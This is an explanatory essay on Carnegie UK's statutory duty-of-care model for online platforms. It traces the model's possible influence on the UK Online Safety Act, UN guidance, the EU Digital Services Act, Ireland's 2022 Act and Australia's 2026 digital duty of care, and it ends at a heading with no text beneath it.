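# Carnegie UK's duty-of-care model for online safety and its spread abroad

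## What Carnegie UK proposed and how it promoted the idea abroad

The statutory duty of care for online platforms is a model of internet regulation that Lorna Woods and William Perrin began to develop in 2018 for Carnegie UK, a British charity. Under the model, a statute requires companies that run social media and similar services to take reasonable steps to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm, and a regulator enforces the duty. The approach is systemic, meaning that the rules apply to how a company designs and runs its service, not to individual pieces of content. The model shaped the UK's Online Safety Act 2023. The European Union, Ireland and Australia have adopted laws with similar features, and the Canadian government has introduced two broadly similar bills. Some of these similarities may come from Carnegie UK's work, but others may have a different source, since regulators in other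 fields had used risk assessment and similar tools for decades.

### The people and the proposal

Woods is Professor of Internet Law at the University of Essex and a former solicitor. Perrin, a trustee of Carnegie UK, worked on regulation in the British government and played a leading part in creating Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Maeve Walsh, a Carnegie associate, joined them in autumn 2018. Woods and Perrin had already helped the MP Anna Turley with a bill on malicious communications in 2016, after seeing how online abuse was affecting women in public life. They wrote their first blog posts on a duty of care unpaid, and the charity, then called Carnegie UK Trust, later paid for some of Woods's time. *Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) consolidated the proposal in April 2019, just before the government set out its own plans in the Online Harms White Paper.

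Carnegie UK compared a social network to an office, a bar or a theme park, which a company owns and the public uses. It thought this comparison was better than the usual argument over whether a network is a publisher, answerable for what appears on it, or a mere carrier of other people's messages. The owner of a social network chooses the software, the terms of service and the resources for enforcing them, and those choices nudge users towards some kinds of behaviour and away from others. Carnegie UK therefore argued that the owner should answer for the foreseeable risks of those choices.

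British law already had a way to regulate places like this. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to protect the health, safety and welfare of staff "so far as is reasonably practicable". The employer works out how, since nobody could write a rule for every workshop and office in the country. An employer may decline a precaution whose cost is grossly out of proportion to an insignificant risk, and does not breach the duty by failing to guard against an unknown danger. The Act also gives lesser protection to non-employees whom the business may affect. Woods and Perrin copied that feature too, thinking of a woman whose intimate pictures someone posts on a service she has never joined.

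The phrase "duty of care" comes from the law of negligence, but that law would be hard to apply to most online harm. English courts have been reluctant to compensate mental injury short of a recognised psychiatric illness, and they seldom hold one party liable for what another has done. Most online harm involves one or both of these problems. A statute can overcome them, but Woods and Perrin's proposal for Carnegie UK gave individuals no right to sue for breach or to take their own complaints to the regulator, whose job was to deal with failures in a company's systems. Only designated bodies could bring a "super-complaint" about a service.

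Woods and Perrin also had to answer the objection that the science was unsettled. They accepted that most studies of social media could show correlation with harm but not causation. Companies change their software so often, sometimes more than once a day, that long-term trials are close to impossible without their co-operation. Woods and Perrin therefore used the precautionary principle, in a version that a British government group on risk assessment had drawn up after the public health controversies of the 1990s. It applies where there is good reason to believe that harm may occur but the risk is too uncertain to assess with confidence. The activity may then proceed "at risk", under supervision, instead of being banned. The principle was developed for hazards to health and the environment, though, and excessive caution about speech can restrict expression in a way that excessive caution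 about a pesticide does not. Woods and Perrin argued that a duty aimed at systems burdens expression less than rules about what people may say.

### The duty in four parts

In December 2019 Woods, Perrin and Walsh turned the proposal into a draft bill, partly to show that a short Act would be enough. Carnegie UK Trust's *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill* has 20 sections and about 60 clauses. Its core is a general duty of care, which requires an operator to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the service does not harm its users and does not "appreciably" harm anyone else. It then gives an open-ended list of harms: terrorism, the stirring up of hatred (including hatred on the basis of sex), fraud, threats to democracy, and harm to the health, safety and well-being of children and vulnerable people.

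The general duty includes three more specific obligations. The operator must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment, wording taken from workplace safety regulations. It must then adopt technical and organisational measures to reduce the risks and to limit any damage already done. Finally, it must keep both the assessment and the measures under review for as long as the service runs. Supporting duties require it to test the service and be open about its risks. Besides drawing on the 1974 Act, the drafters adapted the wording on technical measures from the Data Protection Act 2018. They changed "privacy by design" to safety by design, which means that a company considers users' safety when it builds a feature instead of reacting to harm afterwards.

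The four parts would apply, for example, to a video service whose recommender system, the software that picks what each user sees next, starts showing self-harm material to a 14-year-old.

The general duty applies because the harm is to a child's health and well-being and arises from the operation of the service, regardless of who uploaded the videos. Whether the company has broken the law depends on whether it took sufficient care. As part of its risk assessment, it should have examined beforehand how the recommender treats young users. If the software responds to a long pause on one distressing video by offering ten more, that is a foreseeable risk, and the company has to record it. The company can choose how to mitigate the risk. It might exclude such material from recommendations to under-18s, give less weight to viewing time, or switch off automatic play. Continuing review then requires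 it to check whether the change worked, perhaps with test accounts that imitate a 14-year-old, and to try something else if it did not. If the company changed the recommender significantly, it would have to review the whole assessment.

Under Carnegie UK Trust's draft, Ofcom would supervise the duty of care and approve codes of practice on subjects such as risk assessment and "discovery and navigation techniques", the subject most relevant to recommender systems. A company could depart from a code if it met the duty another way. Ofcom could inspect premises and documents, observe how the company processes users' content, interview willing staff, and order the company to take particular steps. The penalties would be large fines and, as a last resort, blocking the service in the UK. The draft barred Ofcom from requiring general monitoring of what users post. It also gave ministers no role in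 writing the codes, whereas the White Paper would have given the Home Secretary a role in those on terrorism and child abuse.

Notice and takedown requires a platform to remove a particular item after someone reports it. In the same case, the child or a parent would have to find a video and report it, and the company would meet its legal obligation by deleting it. The recommender would carry on as before, and the next video might well be one that nobody had reported. In Carnegie UK Trust's *The Carnegie Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms*, Woods objected to approaches that see solutions "only through the lens of take-down", though she has said that there will probably always be a place for removal. Removal also gives an individual a direct way to get a specific item off the internet, which the systemic duty does not.

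Where Carnegie proposed a single general duty, the Online Safety Act 2023 imposes separate duties for different types of content, although the heading of its main part keeps the words "duties of care". Every service in scope must assess and reduce the risks from illegal content. A service that children are likely to use must also separately assess content harmful to them. Material that encourages self-harm is in the most serious tier of that content, and providers must use proportionate systems designed to prevent children from encountering it. The 14-year-old in the example is therefore covered, arguably more firmly than under Carnegie's draft. Adults lose more from the change. The largest services must offer them tools to filter some kinds of lawful content, but the safety duties do not cover foreseeable harm to adults that involves nothing illegal, even when a design feature plainly causes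 it.

### What counts as evidence of influence

Claims that this model spread abroad rest on three kinds of evidence. The weakest is similarity alone, where a foreign law shares features with the Carnegie model but nothing else connects them. A stronger kind is a record that Woods, Perrin or their colleagues gave evidence or advice to the people making the law. This proves that the lawmakers had access to the idea, but not that they used it. The strongest is an official text in which a government, parliament or public body credits Carnegie's work.

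If another country's online safety rules resemble Carnegie UK's proposal, that is weak evidence that the proposal influenced them. Woods and Perrin openly drew on workplace safety, data protection and environmental law, and others could have used the same sources.

Carnegie UK's accounts of its own influence need similar care because it was campaigning for the model. In May 2019 it told a UN committee that a French expert group had "duplicated" its approach. In the chronology in *Tackling Online Harm and the Online Safety Bill*, it made the milder claim that the French report "references" a duty of care. Such documents are good evidence of whom Carnegie UK met and what it sent them, but much poorer evidence of what the recipients did next.

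### Dublin, November 2019

Carnegie UK made submissions in Ireland and Australia, but made its broadest case for the model to international bodies. On 7 November 2019 Woods gave evidence in Dublin to the International Grand Committee on Disinformation and "Fake News", a gathering of parliamentarians from several countries. She asked them to look for a common model, "perhaps not a model law", that each state could apply in its own way.

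*International Co-operation on Platform Governance* (Woods, 2019), a written statement published the same day, explains why she thought this possible. States disagree about which content is acceptable, and the meaning of a post depends on language and local context. The mechanisms that spread content vary much less. Easy forwarding, the loss of context when one site embeds another's story, and the ranking of outrage above other material work in much the same way across jurisdictions. Legislators therefore have less to agree on if a duty concerns those mechanisms. On this view, the essential parts of the model do not depend on English law. The 1974 Act is a precedent for the technique, but a country without such an Act can still require a company to assess its risks and reduce them.

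The Australian MP Milton Dick objected that arrangements suited to Australia would not work in China or Vietnam, and said he did not want a "one-size-fits-all" system, according to the Irish parliament's *Joint Committee on Communications, Climate Action and Environment díospóireacht* (2019). Woods replied that countries could find common ground on process. They could agree on standards for recommender algorithms, or on whether "likes" have unforeseen effects, and still disagree about particular posts.

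Woods's reply meets only part of the objection. A company cannot assess the risk of harm until someone has defined harm, and Carnegie's own draft bill lists harms including hatred and threats to democracy. A government that regards criticism as a threat to public order could adopt the same system with a different list. Her argument is stronger among states that already share a rough view of free expression, and legislators from such states questioned her most closely about the details. When the US congressman David Cicilline asked what the duty was, Woods said that it was "borrowed from our health and safety at work legislation". Amrin Amin of Singapore asked whether it carried sanctions, and she said it did.

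The members who met in Dublin had clearly heard about the duty of care, but it did not affect the principles they agreed. One of the Irish deputies remarked that they had listened to "a great deal" about it the day before, when Woods and Perrin spoke at a workshop in the city. The nine principles in the Oireachtas' *International Grand Committee meets in Dublin and agrees principles* (2019) call self-regulation insufficient and demand transparency in online political advertising, but contain nothing about a duty of care, risk assessment or the design of services.

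### The United Nations

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child monitors how states apply the Convention on the Rights of the Child and issues "general comments" that explain what the treaty requires. When it began work on a general comment on the digital environment, Carnegie made two submissions. Carnegie UK Trust's *Response to UN Committee on the Rights of the Child (UNCRC) Consultation* (2019), sent that May, urged the committee to consider adopting a precautionary principle like the British one and described the focus on systems and safety by design as having "universal application".

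By November 2020 the committee had a draft, and Carnegie UK Trust's *Response to UN Committee on the Rights of the Child (UNCRC) Consultation* (2020) mostly welcomed it. Its main reservation was about a passage asking states to ensure that providers "enforce their own community content rules". Carnegie thought this would be ineffective if the platforms alone set the rules, and it wanted a regulator to oversee them.

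The final text, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* (2021), resembles both submissions in some respects. It calls for a broad range of measures, "including precautionary ones", but sets no test for when precaution is warranted. It recognises that businesses can contribute to violence against children through the design and operation of their services, and it tells states to require child rights impact assessments from them. The passage that Carnegie criticised now requires providers to enforce "lawful, necessary and proportionate" moderation rules and no longer refers to providers' own community rules.

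That last change is not a clear success for Carnegie, because the new wording does not provide for the regulator it asked for. "Lawful, necessary and proportionate" is the standard language of human rights law on limits to expression, and could easily have come from someone worried about too much moderation. The committee held two rounds of consultation with states, experts and others. On impact assessments, it cited its own 2013 comment on business, which came five years before Woods and Perrin started. The paragraphs on legislation and business do not mention Carnegie or a duty of care. Carnegie's contact with the committee is documented and the text has some similarities to its proposals, but nothing in the record links the two.

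The third approach answered a public request from Fernand de Varennes, who held the UN's independent mandate on minority issues. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on minority issues* (March 2021) dealt with hate speech against minorities on social media and asked states and UN bodies for support in drafting guidelines. Carnegie was not among those he addressed, so it was volunteering its help. In *Ad hoc advice from Carnegie UK to United Nations Special Rapporteur*, Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2021) offered draft guidelines that they had adapted from a British code on hate crime. They asked companies to assess how their design choices spread hate speech, reduce the risks they find, provide remedies and make senior managers responsible. Carnegie UK's *Ad hoc advice to the United Nations Special Rapporteur on Minority Issues* (2021) gave the example of having enough moderators trained in the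 relevant languages and cultures.

This advice is the best practical test of Woods's claim that the model can work without its basis in English law. It builds on the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights instead of the 1974 Act. Those principles already expect companies to identify, prevent and mitigate their effects on human rights. The adaptation works well enough, but it makes influence harder to detect, because a UN official who took risk assessment straight from the Guiding Principles would produce much the same text. The contact with de Varennes is documented, but whether the advice influenced any guidelines he went on to issue is unknown.

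Carnegie UK's contact with UN experts continued into the last stages of the British legislation. In November 2022 it sent a letter, *The Online Safety Bill and Freedom of Speech*, to Irene Khan, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, to offset other representations she had received about the bill. The charity's programme ended in October 2023, the month the bill became law. Woods and Walsh have since continued the work at the Online Safety Act Network.

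## The EU's Digital Services Act and Ireland's 2022 Act

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022 to regulate services that carry other people's content, from web hosts to social networks. Much of the Act deals with individual pieces of content. Users can report illegal content, platforms must give reasons when they remove or demote a post, and the person who posted it can appeal. Articles 34 and 35 come closest to Carnegie UK's model because they require the largest services to look for risks in their own design and reduce them.

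### How Articles 34 and 35 work

The two articles apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Besides social networks, large marketplaces and pornography sites also qualify if they host material from third parties.

Under Article 34, each company must identify and assess the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. Every assessment must include four areas:

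- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The company must consider how its recommender, moderation and advertising systems, its terms of service and its use of data contribute to these risks. It must also weigh how severe and how likely each harm would be. It must carry out the assessment at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

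Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks. It gives examples, such as redesigning a feature or adjusting the recommender system, but leaves the choice to the company. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, interprets this discretion as letting the company decide which of the risks to mitigate as well as how, subject to supervision by the European Commission.

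An independent auditor must check the company's work every year, and the company must keep its compliance department separate from the rest of its management. The Commission supervises the largest services and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, helps the Commission with this supervision. A company has three months after receiving the audit report to publish its assessment, which may be more than a year old by the time the public sees it.

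### A general duty compared with a list of risks

Carnegie UK's draft bill and Articles 34 and 35 use much the same method, in which a company assesses its risks, acts on them and checks the results. They differ most in whom they cover. Carnegie's duty would apply to small operators as well as large ones, although the regulator would expect less of a start-up. A forum with 50,000 users where adults regularly groom children would owe that duty but fall outside Articles 34 and 35.

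The obligation also differs. Carnegie's general duty covers any reasonably foreseeable harm, and its list of harms is only a guide. Woods and Walsh defend this breadth in the Online Safety Act Network's *Response to the Australian Government's Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act*, using the example of Aberfan, the Welsh village where a colliery waste tip collapsed in 1966 and killed nearly 150 people. Safety law at the time protected mine workers, so it did not cover the collapse, which injured none of them.

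The four areas on the EU's list are a minimum, and a company must look for "any systemic risks", so the list is less likely to leave such a gap than it first appears. Meta, for example, added a category for deceptive and misleading content to its 2024 assessments, according to Watolla (2026) in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, a paper from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin.

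The word "systemic" can make the two models look more alike than they are. Woods and Walsh use it to mean that regulation deals with the software and the company's process for finding and reducing hazards. The Online Safety Act Network distinguishes this from systemic risk, which it defines as the possibility that a single event triggers failures across many organisations, sectors or countries. The standard example is a bank whose collapse brings down its lenders.

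The Digital Services Act does not define "systemic risk" and uses the term more loosely than it is used in finance. A recommender that shows self-harm videos to children does not threaten a chain of collapses, but it clearly falls within Article 34. Palumbo suggests that the risks of these very large services are systemic because of the services' reach. A company could therefore argue under the EU's Act that a problem is too small or too local to count, whereas under Carnegie's model a design fault that foreseeably endangers a few vulnerable users is enough to engage the duty.

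In the example of the 14-year-old whose video recommendations turn to self-harm, the two models give similar results if the service is large enough. Article 34 names recommender systems, minors and mental well-being, so the company would have to examine how its recommender affects young users. Article 35 would then require it to take effective measures against any risks it found. A service with ten million EU users would owe neither duty, but Article 28 would still apply unless the company was a small business. That article requires platforms open to children to take appropriate measures to protect their privacy, safety and security.

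### Did the EU take the idea from Carnegie UK?

Carnegie UK's own papers give little support for the claim that the EU's risk duties derive from its model. The model could have influenced the EU through France, where a May 2019 report to the digital ministry proposed a duty of care as the basis for regulating social media. Carnegie at first said that the French had "duplicated" its approach, but two months later it acknowledged in its *Submission to Audiovisual Media Services Consultation* that the report "did not refer to our work".

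The French experts' use of the phrase "duty of care" does not show that they had read Woods and Perrin, though they may have, because the phrase was already familiar in EU law. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 allows member states to impose duties of care on hosting services, as Carnegie UK Trust's *Response To Irish Government Consultation on The Regulation of Harmful Content* (2019) acknowledges. Even if the French did borrow from Carnegie, that would not show that the Commission then borrowed from the French.

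Carnegie was cautious in what it said about the Commission. In May 2020 Carnegie UK Trust told a committee of British MPs that France, "and apparently the European Commission", were considering duty of care models. "Apparently" would be an odd word to use if Carnegie had been advising the Commission. Carnegie UK Trust's *Submission to Petitions Committee Inquiry into Tackling Online Abuse* (2021), written nine months after the Commission had published its proposal, kept the word and added only that the proposal "refers to due diligence obligations". These statements show that Carnegie noticed a resemblance, but not that it had advised the people drafting the Act or that the Commission had credited it.

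The EU also had plenty of other models to draw on. Palumbo traces risk-based regulation from environmental protection and health and safety into many areas of EU policy, including the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016. Financial regulators had long required banks to manage their own risks under supervision. The UN's principles on business and human rights, which emphasise due diligence, are an especially close match for the parts of Article 34 on fundamental rights. Woods and Perrin drew on several of the same traditions, so common sources would explain the similarity between their model and the Digital Services Act at least as well as direct influence would.

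### How the duties have worked in practice

The Board for Digital Services must report each year on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and on the best ways to reduce them. Its first report, published in late 2025, mostly restated what companies and outside groups had already said in public, according to Scott (2025) in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*. Both had raised concerns that recommender systems promote harmful material, such as content associated with gender-based violence, to increase engagement. Regulators still depended largely on the companies to tell them about problems.

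Watolla argues that the Board failed to do its job. The Board's chapter on risks follows the four areas of Article 34 in the same order, without establishing which risks are most common or how they vary between countries. It also lists mitigation measures without judging whether any work.

Companies' risk assessments are hard to compare. Watolla found that Snapchat rates the severity of a risk on a three-point scale, Pinterest on four points and TikTok on five, while Google uses no scale. Facebook put the risk from child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before its safeguards and tier 2 after them, while Pinterest's rating for illegal content fell from medium to low. Readers cannot tell from these ratings which service is safer, or whether the safeguards reduced risk as much as the companies claim.

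Watolla's criticism that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised is less convincing. She quotes the Board's statement that the report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", which on its face means the opposite of her claim.

The Commission's enforcement has been more demanding than the Board's report. In the first half of 2026 it fined the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million over its risk assessment. According to Sarah K's overview for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce and had not properly examined its own service, including whether its recommender amplified illegal products. The Commission later backed the company's plan to fix this, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its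 action plan* (2026).

Temu's second case illustrates that a company must mitigate risks adequately as well as assess them. On 17 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Temu's mitigation was also inadequate. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* lists ineffective product checks, weak moderation and an ineffective system of sanctions. Temu can reply before the Commission makes any final decision.

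The largest penalty in these cases was also against a marketplace. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to take adequate measures against the sale of prohibited, unsafe or counterfeit goods, according to The Munich Eye's *EU Imposes Record Fine on AliExpress for Digital Services Act Violations*.

The cases about addictive design are closer to what Woods and Perrin had in mind. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach over features such as infinite scroll, which keeps supplying new videos and can put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings on Facebook and Instagram (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive'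 design features*, 2026). The Commission can bring such a case without a user reporting a particular video, because its complaint is about how the service delivers videos in general. Defending that complaint through a final decision and a court challenge would be a harder test than the Commission has faced over counterfeit goods.

Meta faces other cases under the same articles. The Commission described Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 as "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not properly considered outside evidence of how many such children use its services. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found fault with Meta's assessment and mitigation of scam advertisements. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* puts the number of these advertisements in the millions and their views in the billions.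 Meta had already given deception its own category in 2024, so it can hardly have overlooked the risk, but if the Commission is right, it still did not deal with that risk adequately.

The Act's rules on individual items of content still apply alongside these cases. On 30 November the Commission accepted Meta's commitments to make it easier to report illegal content and to complain, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026).

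### Does risk management favour the companies?

Some legal scholars argue that risk management itself tends to favour the companies it regulates, however well the Commission applies it, because the law's terms are vague and the companies interpret them first. There is no agreed definition of damage to "civic discourse", for example. A company can therefore choose a definition that suits it, measure the risk with data it collected for commercial purposes, and pick a cheap remedy, such as rewording a content policy instead of having engineers rebuild a recommendation system. Because the assessments appear so late, critics and regulators may also debate the issues in the company's terms.

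On this view, companies' risk assessments miss the most important questions. Each company assesses its own service, so no one has to consider what happens when every major platform adopts the same policy. One platform may have good reasons to ban sexual content, but if they all do, adults have no prominent place to discuss it. A company also won't conclude that its advertising business is the main risk and close it. Stronger state control would not necessarily solve this, because governments may also prefer to treat risk as a matter of removing unwelcome posts, which companies can do without changing their business.

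Eder (2024) gives the best reply in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*. He accepts that the standards are vague but thinks that public authorities should not define them more precisely. A government can limit carbon emissions because it can measure them, but if it set similar limits on how platforms rank political speech, it would gain power over the debate that decides elections. Eder instead proposes a "virtuous loop", in which companies publish assessments, civil society groups challenge them, and auditors and regulators press the companies to respond in the next round, so that the standards become more precise with each cycle. He adds that the alternative, individual appeals, cannot address the design of a recommender and leaves users to hold platforms to account.

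The enforcement record partly supports both sides. The Commission rejected Temu's generic assessment and criticised Meta for neglecting outside evidence, so companies cannot define the risks however they like. Its case against infinite scroll also challenges a feature that helps platforms hold the attention they sell to advertisers. But these corrections came from a regulator with the power to fine, and Eder's loop depends on outside groups seeing the assessments in time to contest them. Late publication seriously weakens his scheme, though legislators could fix it.

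### Ireland: from a takedown scheme to binding codes

Carnegie UK's contact with Irish lawmakers is better documented. In autumn 2018 it briefed Donnchadh Ó Laoghaire TD, an opposition member of the Irish parliament who had already introduced a digital safety bill. Around the same time, Senator Catherine Noone argued that social media companies should owe a "statutory duty of care". Carnegie reported this but did not claim to have inspired her. The government announced plans for an online safety law in March 2019 and opened a consultation.

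Carnegie UK Trust responded to the consultation in April, seven months before Woods gave evidence in Dublin. It objected to starting from the question of how to require platforms to remove harmful content. The government had asked whether a regulator should oversee the platforms' own notice and takedown systems or decide on individual items itself. Carnegie thought a scheme built around takedown was "too reactive" and would endanger legitimate speech. It wanted the regulator to start from the risk of harm. Companies would measure harm on their services, publish a plan to reduce it, then measure again, and the regulator would step in if the level did not fall.

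Carnegie also warned that creating a wholly new regulator would cause delay. Ireland's Online Safety and Media Regulation Act 2022 did create a new regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (the media commission), although it absorbed the existing broadcasting authority. The commission can designate online services and make binding online safety codes for them. A code may set standards for how services moderate and deliver content, and may require companies to assess the risk from harmful material. A company that breaks a code can be fined up to €20 million or 10% of its turnover, whichever is higher.

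The Irish Act therefore provides for systemic regulation without imposing Carnegie's general duty of care. A company's obligations depend on the codes, which in turn depend on categories of content. One group of categories covers material connected with listed criminal offences. The others are bullying or humiliation, the promotion of eating disorders, the encouragement of self-harm or suicide, and information about methods of either. Content in this second group counts as harmful only if it creates a risk to someone's life, or a reasonably foreseeable risk of significant harm to their physical or mental health. Carnegie also uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable", but lawyers in both countries had used it in negligence cases for generations. In the Irish Act it helps define harmful content, whereas in Carnegie's model it determines what a company must guard against.

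Two other sources explain much of the Act. In 2016, before Woods and Perrin began their work, Ireland's Law Reform Commission had recommended a digital safety commissioner to oversee takedown. The EU's revised Audiovisual Media Services Directive of 2018 then required Ireland to regulate video-sharing platforms, which it did through the 2022 Act. The directive requires "appropriate measures" to protect children from harmful videos, and the general public from incitement to hatred and certain criminal content. Carnegie UK Trust welcomed the directive's approach to children because it let companies choose the method, much as a duty of care would. Irish officials could therefore have arrived at a systemic approach by following the directive. Carnegie put its case to the Irish government, but its submission doesn't show whether officials acted on it.

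Ireland's choices matter beyond its borders because, under the directive, a platform generally answers to the regulator in the country where it has its EU base, and for many of the largest platforms that is Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán adopted its first Online Safety Code in October 2024. The code requires designated video-sharing platforms to prohibit several kinds of harmful video, including those that promote self-harm, and to provide parental controls. It also requires age checks to keep children away from pornography and extreme violence. The general obligations took effect in November 2024 and the more detailed ones in July 2025. The Irish High Court dismissed a challenge to the code by X that same month.

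Under the code, the platform in the earlier example must ban videos that promote self-harm and act on reports of them, but the code has no specific rules for the software that recommends them. Coimisiún na Meán consulted on such measures in late 2023 but left them out of the final version. For the largest platforms, the European Commission is responsible for addressing that problem under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act.

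## Australia: from removing content to a digital duty of care

Australia set up the world's first dedicated online safety regulator in 2015, seven years before the Irish Act and the Digital Services Act. The regulator, now called the eSafety Commissioner, relied mainly on strong powers to have harmful material taken down, which the Online Safety Act 2021 extended. In November 2026 the Australian Parliament added a "digital duty of care" to the Act. Carnegie UK and then the Online Safety Act Network had each argued for such a duty to the government.

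### The 2021 Act and Carnegie UK's submission

The 2021 Act has four complaint and removal schemes, which cover the cyberbullying of children, serious abuse of adults, intimate images shared without consent, and illegal or restricted material. A victim of bullying or abuse first complains to the platform. Under the Act as passed, if the material was still up after 48 hours, the Commissioner could order the platform to remove it.

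Two other parts of the Act dealt with how companies run their services. Industry codes and standards, which the Commissioner could enforce, covered illegal and restricted material and relied on Australia's classification scheme for films and games. The Basic Online Safety Expectations were broader but not binding. The Commissioner could make a company report on how it was meeting them, but could not fine it for falling short.

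In February 2021, before the bill reached Parliament, Carnegie UK offered its model as a "point of comparison" in its *Submission to the Australian government consultation on the Online Safety Bill*, and attached its own draft bill. It described the Australian approach as "more overtly focused" on rapid notification and takedown. It accepted that takedown and the Expectations had a place in a systemic scheme, but thought that the most effective action would come "further upstream", before many people had seen the content.

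The Act that Parliament passed that June still relied mainly on removing content, and the Expectations still carried no penalty. The Expectations look a little like Carnegie's model, but they were already in the bill when Carnegie commented on it, so they cannot have come from its submission.

### The 2024 review

The government brought forward a statutory review of the Act by a year and chose Delia Rickard, a former deputy chair of Australia's competition regulator, to lead it. In the terms of reference, published in March 2024, the government asked whether the Act should impose a duty of care "similar to the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023" or to the primary duty in Australia's work health and safety legislation. It thus officially acknowledged the British statute, though not Carnegie UK. The work health and safety legislation is the Australian counterpart of the workplace law from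 which Woods and Perrin had started.

Woods wanted Australia to adopt the idea without the UK Act's structure. In *The dangers of pluralisation*, published in The Policymaker in April 2024, she and Rys Farthing of the think tank Reset Australia argued for one duty instead of separate duties for different types of content. Separate duties leave gaps, they wrote, because some harmful designs, such as "dark patterns" (interfaces that deceive users), have nothing to do with a type of content. They also argued that a platform designs its recommender and decides how to staff its moderation team before it knows what anyone will post, but a duty tied to particular content makes it assess those systems after the content has arrived.

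The argument about gaps is stronger. An established platform knows from experience that some users will post self-harm material, and can plan for it before launching a new feature. But if a law covers only content, a company has no reason to examine a screen that tricks people into sharing their contacts.

The Online Safety Act Network made a similar case in its submission to the review. Under the UK Act, a company has to classify content before it knows which rules apply. The Network thought this drew discussion towards removing content and made addictive design hard to address. It also argued that a duty of care would bring Australia into line with the EU and the UK, and make it harder for foreign companies to "pick off" Australian regulators. The Network admitted that it had few practical examples of the UK Act going wrong, since Ofcom was still consulting on how to apply it.

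Rickard (2024), in *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021*, concluded that the existing approach had helped many people but could not cope with the scale of the problem. She recommended an overarching duty on all services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Companies would apply safety by design to new services and to significant changes to existing ones. The largest and riskiest would also assess their risks at least once a year, reduce them, measure the results and report on them. The regulator would write mandatory codes, but could act against a breach before any code existed. Rickard also recommended keeping the removal schemes and raising the maximum penalty from A$782,500 to A$50 million or 5% of global turnover, whichever is greater.

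These steps closely match the four parts of Carnegie's duty, but Rickard's list of harms is narrower than Carnegie's. Her five groups were harms to young people, damage to health or wellbeing, encouragement of dangerous practices such as self-harm, threats to national security or cohesion, and anything else illegal. Scams and threats to democracy were outside the scope of her review, but Carnegie's draft bill covered both.

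Rickard said the UK and the EU had moved to a systems approach and that Canada was looking to do so. She compared the duty she recommended to the one in Australian workplace law. She did not mention Carnegie UK in that explanation. Her report does have a section on why one overarching duty is preferable to several, as Woods had been arguing publicly for months. This is the closest match between Woods's advice and an official Australian recommendation. But Australian workplace law already had a single primary duty, and a reviewer who started there could have reached the same conclusion without Woods's help.

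### From the review to a draft law

The government took almost eighteen months to respond in full. Michelle Rowland, then communications minister, had already committed it to a duty of care in the Australian Government's *New duty of care obligations on platforms will keep Australians safer online*. Independent MP Zoe Daniel introduced her own bill at the end of 2024, but it lapsed, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Digital duty of care*. Parliament meanwhile set a minimum age of 16 for social media, which took effect in December 2025.

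In its *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026), the Australian Government supported "a singular and overarching duty of care". It rejected Rickard's proposal to automatically place every service used by more than 10% of Australians in the highest tier, a threshold much like the EU's. The duty would instead apply wherever a service posed a risk of harm to Australians. This is closer to Carnegie's approach, in which small operators also owe the duty.

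In May 2026 the Australian government set out its plans in *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*. According to Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws*, the proposed duty extended beyond social media to messaging apps, games, dating and pornography sites, generative AI, app stores, internet providers and operating systems.

A draft law followed on 8 September, with two weeks for comment. Under Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), anyone responsible for an online service had to ensure a "safe online environment" so far as was reasonably practicable. The draft defined such an environment by three kinds of protection:

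- for everyone in Australia, protection from listed "seriously harmful" material and conduct, including child sexual abuse, threats of violence, support for terrorism and encouragement of suicide or self-harm;
- for children, protection from further material, such as pornography and the promotion of disordered eating, and from harms associated with a service's design features;
- for children under 16 on social media, a ban on features with "negative behavioural impacts", among them endless feeds, counts of views and followers, and recommenders that use information linked to an account.

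The definition of "reasonably practicable" came almost word for word from Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011. A company had to weigh how likely and how serious a harm was, what it knew or should have known, what remedies were available, and whether their cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The drafters added the effect on privacy to these factors. Carnegie's draft bill used a similar test, but the Australian drafters evidently worked from their own country's law.

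Every provider also had to carry out a written risk assessment, unless the minister exempted it because its service posed little risk or had few Australian users. The assessment had to identify all reasonably foreseeable risks, the content and design features behind them, and the people they might affect. The provider had to record what it was doing about each risk, how well it expected the measures to work, and why. It had to repeat the assessment at least once a year and before any change that might add to the risks. This is more specific than Carnegie's draft, particularly in requiring a company to explain why it expects a measure to work, and a regulator could later compare that expectation with the result.

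### The law passed in November 2026

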